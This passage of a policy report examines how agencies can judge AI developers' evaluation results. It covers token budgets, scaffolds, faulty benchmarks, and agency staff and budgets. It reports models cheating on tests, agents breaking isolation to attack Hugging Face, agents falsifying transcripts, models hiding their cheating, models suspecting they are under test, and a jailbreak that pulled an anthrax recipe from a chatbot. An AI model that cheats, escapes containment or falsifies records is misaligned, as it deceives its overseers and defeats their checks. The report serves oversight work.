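A score is precise if it would hardly change when the same evaluators ran the same kind of test again, and valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark with thousands of tasks can give a very precise score that is still invalid, for instance if a model can look up many of the answers online. In the formula S = A + M + E, adding tasks shrinks the noise, E, but does not change M, the contribution of the measuring method.

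M often doesn't cancel out when an official compares two models. It would if the same fault added five points to both scores, but the same test can favor one model over the other. A newer model may make better use of a large token budget than its predecessor, or may have seen more of a public test's answers during training.

### How many tokens the model may use

Evaluators cap the tokens a model may use on each task, partly to save money and partly to keep results comparable over time. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference on hacking tasks because many models got stuck before reaching it. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed. Each had run some of its private hacking tasks with limits far above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of acting and seeing the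 result.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates themselves precisely.

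McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work beyond hacking. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model had five attempts at every task, with token limits ten to a thousand times higher than usual. Adding AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests brought the total to 12 models. Higher limits helped a great deal in hacking, mathematics and expert knowledge, but on the medical benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

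A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it has an especially large effect on time horizons. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks went from about 2 hours to about 14. A developer that raised its cap similarly between two reports could therefore show a sevenfold rise without changing the model. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, a sevenfold rise looks like 13 months of progress.

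The rule of equal gains per doubling also shows how unequal budgets distort benchmark scores. Suppose a developer's old model solved 30% of a benchmark's tasks with 2 million tokens per task, and its new model solved 42% with 10 million. The larger budget is 2.3 doublings of the smaller one. If the old model gains 5 points per doubling, it would have scored 30 + 5 × 2.3, or about 42%, with the larger budget, so the difference in budgets would account for nearly all of the 12-point gain.

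Matching the budgets can also make a jump appear. Suppose two other models both solve 30% of the tasks with 2 million tokens, but the older one gains 3 points each time the token budget doubles and the newer one gains 6.

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 10 million | 37% | 44% | 7 points |
| 50 million | 44% | 58% | 14 points |

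A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would truthfully report no improvement. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because scores stop at 100% and many models level off well before that. An official therefore shouldn't use it to predict scores far beyond the tested budgets.

The right token budget for a test depends on the question. To tell whether ability has jumped, an official needs both models' scores at the same budgets and a trend line from tests with the same cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives AISI's doubling times for models from the past year as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. For a danger threshold, the most relevant score is the one at a budget that a well-funded attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at small budgets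 are more informative about attackers with little money. AISI knows that the 2.5-million cap understates ability, but still uses it for its main trend because without it the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Too small a token budget usually lowers a score, and this is the easiest flaw to find in a written report. The official needs to know each model's token cap and how many failed runs hit it. If hardly any did, more tokens would probably have changed little. Both numbers fit in a one-page report, but AISI notes that evaluators don't consistently publish their limits.

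### Tools, tuning and second tries

The scaffold around a model can affect its score as much as the budget does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The simplest had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The other two had it plan first, and one of those also had it review its progress.

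On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's two weaker models did. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the others, which may account for part of the gap between scaffolds.

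A company that improves its scaffold between two models will therefore tend to overstate how much the model itself has improved. An agency that uses its own generic scaffold could understate the improvement, scoring the new model 20 points below the company's figure even if both teams ran their tests correctly. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in their time-horizon study and did less for the others. Three engineers could do that much work in about a week, a good part of the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows.

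A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in one version of the experiment told them whether each answer was right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try. It scores 10% with one try, and 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, with ten tries if it is told when it has succeeded. Either number can be a fair measure. A hacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, so the higher figure may be more realistic for hacking. Someone who asks a model for laboratory advice may have to wait weeks to find out whether it was right.

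A short report can list the tools, the number of tries and the feedback. It can't show how much more the model would have done with a better scaffold, because someone would have to build that scaffold and test the model with it to find out.

### Faults in the test itself

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from August 2024 until early 2026. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in an open-source project. The model is given a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark and had three engineers review every candidate task for fairness, but it stopped reporting scores in February 2026 for reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

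OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests rejected correct fixes that weren't written in a particular way. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. A model that failed the 82 faulty tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so even a much better model could hardly have scored higher.

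The answers had also leaked into training data, because the tasks come from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail that was missing from the task description but appeared in the project's later release notes. Memorization helps most on unfair tasks, so scores near the maximum increasingly depended on what a model had seen in training.

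Overly strict tests lower a score, and leaked answers raise it. Leaks also distort comparisons, because a later model's training data is more likely to include the leaked answers. Suppose two equally able models each solve 45% of tasks they haven't seen, and the answers to 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks appeared online after the first model's training but before the second's. If the second model solves 90% of the leaked tasks, its score is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 90, or 54%, which is nine points higher than the first model's even though it is no more able.

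OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, human engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete fixes. But even if every broken task had gone from a fail to a pass, sound tasks would still account for at least 27 of the 57 percentage points gained. The benchmark overstated or understated the progress by an unknown amount, but much of the rise was probably real.

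To find such faults, a reviewer needs the tasks, the grader's code and examples of the answers it rejected. A short report would not show these faults, since OpenAI itself missed them when it first checked SWE-bench Verified. For a public benchmark, an agency can look up what others have found. A company's private hacking test is less likely to have leaked, but perhaps nobody outside the company has checked its graders.

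### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a task without doing what the task was meant to test. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, defined evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or "knew" it was doing something wrong. CAISI explained in its background to the work that only the evaluator's intention matters for a score's validity.

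AISI published its own findings in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It used an AI monitor to search the transcripts of its hacking tests for actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that there were five models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1%. The measured rates are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

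The cheating rate did not rise or fall consistently with ability, and AISI suspects that it depends largely on how each company trains its models. But when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated more often, according to CAISI. The two results may be compatible, since a task with no honest solution is unusual. Either way, an official can't assume that two models cheat equally often.

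An attempt to cheat does not always affect the score. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and they know of no case in which successful cheating inflated a published result. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past records for successful cheating and found it in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software vulnerabilities. A rate of 0.3% hardly matters, but if the newer of two models cheated successfully in 4.8% of its runs and the older one never did, that could account for almost half of the 11-point gap in the invented hacking example.

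Sometimes cheating makes it impossible to settle on a number at all. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
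| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time implied by METR's earlier results. Counting the runs as failures may understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.

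Reviewers find cheating mainly by reading transcripts, which are also imperfect evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

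Agents that share what they find also don't produce independent runs, so the usual interval around their score is too narrow. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although always on a small scale. An agency that re-analyses a developer's data needs to know whether the model could have altered the records. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over almost three weeks, and had more than a thousand long transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

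Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't help much. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. A short report's statement that "we found no cheating" is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also explains how it checked. Even careful evaluators can miss differences between their methods and those of others. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency learned, from transcripts other evaluators had posted, that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without.

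### When the model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. It matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users or ignore restrictions. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering that possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. The 96% figure therefore makes the results harder to interpret but doesn't show that they were wrong.

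Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). In ordinary use, where it suspects nothing, the rate would be about seven times as high. Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but that leaves about 40 of every 1,000. Those runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as having especially short or simple tasks.

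In tests of ability, the bias could lower or raise a score. A model might hold back on a dangerous task if it thinks evaluators are watching, or help more readily with an attack that it takes for a harmless exercise. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, but METR did not estimate how much this changed the score. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly obvious. It said it could become more worried about a later model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

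Researchers look for test awareness mainly in the model's written reasoning, so an agency needs transcripts that include it. Companies don't always provide these, and AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. Reasoning that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one, since AISI found models that cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A short report could give the share of runs in which the model mentioned a possible test, but it would have to explain how the developer counted them.

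### What a developer's report has to contain

CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts or, if they can't, the settings they used and how they checked for cheating. AISI asks them to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues want scores at a range of budgets, with the same range for each generation of models. Together with the statistics in the previous section, these recommendations suggest a minimum for a report that an official could interpret:

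- **Models:** the exact version of each model, whether its safeguards were on, and how many versions and benchmarks the developer tested before choosing what to report.
- **Tasks:** how many there were, where they came from, whether the answers are public and since when, and a list of passes and failures on every run for both models.
- **Limits:** the caps on tokens, turns and time, the scores at two or more matching budgets, and the number of failed runs that hit a cap.
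- **Scaffold:** the tools, internet access, number of tries and feedback, and anything that changed between the old model's test and the new one's.
- **Grading:** how the grader decides, how often it erred on a sample that people checked, and whether the developer regraded the old model's answers.
- **Cheating:** how many transcripts the developer reviewed and by what method, how many cases it found, and the score with those cases counted as failures and as successes.
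- **Test awareness:** for tests of behaviour, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and the results with and without those runs.

The developer could report all of this without revealing the model's weights or printing dangerous answers, and everything except the list of passes and failures would fit on two or three pages. In the invented hacking example, such a report would have let the official account for the unequal token budgets and the leftover answer file without seeing any logs. This weakens the premise that officials always need more than a written report to judge results soundly. But the developer or the agency would still have had to rerun the test for the official to learn what the old model would score under fair conditions.

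The report would also depend on the developer's own checks, because a company that had overlooked the leftover file would have reported no cheating. An agency can test for this by asking for a random sample of transcripts, which it should choose itself. If the model cheated in 2% of its runs, a sample of 20 transcripts would contain no examples about two times out of three. The agency would need about 150 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

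CAISI explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* that it had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it used AI models to screen them and had people check the results. The AI reviewers mistook some legitimate hacking solutions for cheating, and became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. An agency that asks for 150 transcripts should therefore ask for the intended solutions as well.

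## Who would do the work: staff, pay and turnover

Whoever reads those 150 transcripts must know enough about hacking to tell an unusual solution from a cheat. Governments compete for such people with AI companies, which pay far more. The number of them an agency employs limits how many developers' reports it can check, and how thoroughly.

### The skills each depth requires

Reading evaluation results takes few people, but they have to know how evaluations go wrong. An official with a general policy background could notice that a developer had left out the token cap, but probably couldn't say whether the developer's method of looking for cheating was good enough, or whether 47 and 58 tasks out of 100 are far enough apart to matter.

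Re-analysis needs a statistician and several people who understand the subject of the test, such as hackers to read hacking transcripts or biologists to check laboratory advice. The statistician could compare two lists of passes and failures in an afternoon, but reading the transcripts takes much longer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of the American centre's work, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

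Replication also requires evaluation engineers, who build the scaffold, run the attempts and keep the model from reaching systems outside the test. They also do the elicitation, which is largely trial and error. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes four AISI experts who asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Less skilled testers might have stopped at the refusal and reported that the safeguards worked.

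Some questions also require knowledge of how companies train leading models. Suppose a developer says that its model's hacking score jumped because of a longer final stage of training. Someone who has run such training could judge whether that is plausible and whether another few weeks of it would produce a further jump. The same knowledge helps in judging a claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. People gain this knowledge mostly by working at the companies.

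### Which agencies have these people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has most of these skills in-house. It says its technical staff come from industry, universities and non-profit labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The Star also lists weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers among the staff.

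AISI has privileged access to AI companies, but its researchers don't receive information about how the companies train and create their top models, according to The Star. Companies may still explain their safeguards and plans. Former lab employees bring some knowledge of training methods with them, though it presumably goes out of date within a year or two.

The American centre has similar expertise but much less of it. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, describes most of CAISI's staff as computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts, many with experience at leading AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. For biological and chemical tests, IFP expects the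 centre to work with departments that already have such specialists, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

The European Commission's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services receive documents, so they mainly need staff to read them. If eight large developers each sent California a summary every quarter, and two people spent a week on each one, that would take 64 person-weeks a year, or between one and two full-time jobs. California would still have to find one or two people who understand evaluations, and its office is an emergency-management agency that would otherwise have little use for such specialists. The AI Office needs more staff if it questions companies about their Model Reports or tests models itself.

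### Budgets and headcounts

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. A May 2026 article in The Star gives a total of roughly 100 employees. The article also compares £360 million of government backing for AISI with about $10 million for the American centre, which overstates the gap because the first figure covers several years and the second covers one.

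Comparisons of annual budgets also differ. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 says the American centre, CAISI, is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether a loan is counted. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. IFP counts half of the loan in each year, which brings the fiscal 2026 total to $15 million. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times the appropriation alone and 5.9 times the appropriation plus half the loan.

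The lower figure is probably the better guide to the centre's current position, because the loan covered spending only until the federal fiscal year ended in September, unless somebody extended it. The $10 million is also a maximum, since the congressional text quoted by Federal Budget IQ allows "up to $10,000,000".

CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute. Transformer says that AISI has more than three times as many staff. The two staffs also have very different amounts of other work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 alone gave CAISI fifteen tasks, including research on Chinese models, standards for secure data centres and help with a hackathon.

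In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give a spending period. If the money were spread over three years, it would raise AISI's budget by about 60%, to £106 million a year.

In Washington, a larger budget for CAISI is still only a proposal. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise it from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP gives the request as $27 million. Either figure would more than double the centre's budget, but the increase would have to come out of a smaller total, because the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House markup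 is slightly lower, at $725.4 million.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. A House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. He told colleagues that nobody could yet know the exact amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

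Congress was still negotiating fiscal 2027 funding in early December, with a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's level, so the centre began the fiscal year with roughly its previous funding, without the proposed increase.

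### Pay and hiring

Apart from senior leaders, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, which The Star converts to about $195,000. The ordinary American federal pay scale reached $195,200 in 2025. The two agencies can therefore offer almost the same salaries, and their difference in size comes from their budgets. AISI has recruited about 100 people at that pay, which suggests that the American centre could recruit more if it had the money.

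US federal pay is far below what AI companies offer. The America First Policy Institute says that even median software engineers at AI companies earn more than $500,000. Federal agencies can add bonuses, but total pay is normally capped at $250,600. Exceeding that limit requires special authority, such as the "critical position pay" that the federal personnel office can approve.

Recruits may also have to give up shares. American officials with company experience often have to sell most of their equity in technology firms. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, which gives an idea of what the sale cost him. Few engineers own such early stakes, but many at the leading companies receive part of their pay in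 shares.

Agencies therefore appeal to people willing to serve for a year or two. Some AISI staff have turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what they call a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the July hearing covered by FedScoop that the American centre should recruit in the same way and would need resources to do so.

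Short stays reduce the work an agency can do with a given number of staff. If 24 people stay for two years on average, the agency has to replace 12 of them every year. If each newcomer needs three months to become useful, the agency loses three person-years of work annually, an eighth of its capacity. But regularly hiring people straight from the companies would keep its knowledge of training methods up to date.

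The main American scheme for short-term recruits is the US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025. It plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows serving one or two years in technical jobs across the government, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. By late May 2026 it had brought in 10 employees, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump's order of 2 June told the personnel office to expand cyber hiring through the scheme within 60 days. The scheme could help the centre find candidates faster, but it wouldn't lower the cost of employing them, because agencies pay the fellows' salaries.

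A centre with little money might find staff in other ways. Agencies can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres and share the cost with the employer. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Reservists could help when several reports arrive at once, although anyone on an AI company's payroll would have a conflict of interest in judging its results or a rival's. Obernolte offered an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to fulfil its mission, but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting.

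| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million, about $88 million, before the October 2026 increase | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 20 to 30 full-time employees |
| Normal top salary | £145,000, about $195,000 | $195,200 before bonuses |
| Leadership | Interim director since September 2025 | Acting director since Chris Fall's resignation in July 2026 |

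### Three directors in a year

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that the decision was attributed in part to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

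These changes don't seem to have stopped the technical work. Two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing and researching leading models as it had since its creation. But a director matters for getting access from companies, arguing for money and making sure ministers hear the findings. Burns's removal may also put off the people the centre most needs, if researchers at AI companies conclude that they could lose a job there because of their employer's politics.

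In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an article in The Information based on unnamed officials. The Associated Press's account of informal reporting to the White House is also based on unnamed sources. The arrangement may have begun earlier, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before.

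Critics who see a loss of independence told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal makes the worry more plausible, since it shows that the White House was prepared to act on its view of one company when choosing who would run the tests. The centre's halt to publication also makes it more plausible, because outsiders are less likely to notice if somebody changes a finding.

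Others expect the centre to gain influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Transformer's account partly supports this. The centre was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall had been briefed on Mythos's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect.

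An official who works near the decision-makers can explain a test result in person, but may also feel more pressure to give them the answer they want. Formal independence was already limited, because the Commerce Department also answers to the president.

The move hasn't clearly brought more money. Kratsios said in July that the centre could benefit from more resources, but his office has a budget of $8.0 million and an estimated 33 positions, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He couldn't fund the centre's growth out of that, so any large increase would have to come from Congress or elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Three senior people are 10% to 15% of a staff of 20 to 30, and if they spend much of their time on White House business, the centre loses some of its most experienced judges of test results.

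### What a properly staffed centre would cost

IFP estimates that the American centre would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million a year to carry out everything in the AI Action Plan related to readiness for advanced AI. With the smaller budget, it would run basic tests on new models and set baseline standards. With the larger one, it would test more models more often and have staff for intelligence work, industry and international standards.

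IFP starts from a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000. It adds one support worker for every 6 to 10 technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the resulting total for contractors and grants, and 8% for compute. The full cost per employee is therefore $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000.

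The centre's headcount supports the figure of $454,000 per person. At that rate, its recent budgets of $10 million and $15 million would pay for 22 and 33 people, close to the 20 to 30 it employed. The same calculation shows roughly how many people each proposal would fund.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | 22 |
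| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $28 million | Fiscal 2027 request | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |

The $84 million is harder to reproduce. IFP's four areas of work cost $3.5 million for bringing in experts, $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running tests, and $10.2 million for sharing the findings, a total of $52 million. If these are staff costs, adding support workers at the stated ratios and then applying the percentages gives between $74 million and $79 million. Leadership salaries may make up the rest. The 10% for overheads may also count some costs twice, since IFP based the 1.8 multiplier on NIST's whole internal operating cost per dollar of salary. Without the 10%, the total would be about $76 million.

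Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. IFP expects finished tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so the people who build them can move on to running them. Recent experience suggests that tests go out of date sooner. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after about a year and a half, and the leading models have solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. An agency that has to keep replacing its tests can't move many of the people who write them to running them.

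AISI's accounts also suggest that non-staff costs take a larger share of its budget than in IFP's costing, where overheads, contractors and compute together make up only 23%. If AISI has about 100 employees, its £66 million budget works out at £660,000 each, more than four times its normal top salary. Even if each employee cost twice that salary, staff would account for less than half of the budget. The comparison is rough, because AISI funds outside research and its headcount may have grown, but a centre doing similar work might need more than 8% for compute.

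IFP favours a larger centre, and its estimate is in line with those of others who do, such as Obernolte (nearly $100 million) and the America First Policy Institute ($50 million to $100 million). All these estimates cover the centre's whole mission, so an agency that only had to judge developers' results would need much less.

### A staffing calculation

The following numbers are hypothetical. An agency receives eight reports of internal evaluation results a month, and two people spend a week reading each one. Two of them look important enough for re-analysis, which takes five people two weeks. One of those two is then replicated, which takes ten people four weeks. Each full-time employee costs $350,000 a year and works 48 weeks, or four weeks a month.

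| Depth | Reports a month | Work per report | Person-weeks a month | Full-time staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 | 2 people × 1 week | 16 | 4 | $1.4 million |
| Re-analysis | 2 | 5 people × 2 weeks | 20 | 5 | $1.75 million |
| Replication | 1 | 10 people × 4 weeks | 40 | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Total | | | 76 | 19 | $6.65 million |

The work would occupy fewer than one in five of AISI's technical staff, but 63% to 95% of all employees at CAISI, who also have to write standards and test Chinese models. Judging by headcount alone, the premise that agencies lack enough skilled staff is therefore fairly convincing for CAISI and weak for AISI. The assumed workload is not excessive, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if spread evenly since its first company agreements in August 2024.

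The $6.65 million covers only the analysts. Adding one support worker for every six analysts, plus IFP's allowances for overheads, contractors and compute, raises the cost to about $10.1 million, almost exactly the American centre's annual appropriation. That total still excludes the people who write the tests, and in IFP's costing, developing tests and standards costs nearly twice as much as monitoring AI and running tests.

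An agency staffed for an average month would also be short of people in busy ones. If reports that deserve replication arrive at random, averaging one a month, two or more will arrive in about 26% of months. A month with two would need 29 people. An agency with 19 would be one person short of running both replications even if it dropped all its reading and re-analysis, so it would have to postpone one. Such months would be more common if companies released competing models within days of each other.

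The calculation also treats employees as interchangeable, but a virologist can't do much on a hacking replication. If only six of the 19 could do serious cyber work, a ten-person hacking test would take longer or rely on outsiders, even in a quiet month. Staff who stay only two years add to the shortage, since replacing nine or ten of the 19 each year, with three months' training apiece, would take more than two person-years.

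The reading and re-analysis take only nine people. An agency could keep those staff in-house and bring in outside evaluators for the monthly replication. It would need the contracts and any security clearances in place before the developer's report arrived.

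## Clearances, secrecy and compute

Outside evaluators under contract to an agency cannot check a developer's result without permission to see it, a secure place to handle it, and the computing power to rerun the test. An agency can have one of these without the others, though they are often lumped together as a problem of "clearances". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, did not. CISA employs many cleared staff, so vetting can hardly have been the reason. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic over access.

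### When a clearance is needed

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information, which officials have marked as such because its release could damage national security. A developer's trade secrets, such as its training methods and unreleased models, are not classified. They may be worth billions, but the company protects them mainly through contracts. An official who reads the report on the invented hacking test needs a nondisclosure agreement and a reason to see it, but not a clearance. The American framework for testing models before release should work similarly, since it is meant to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

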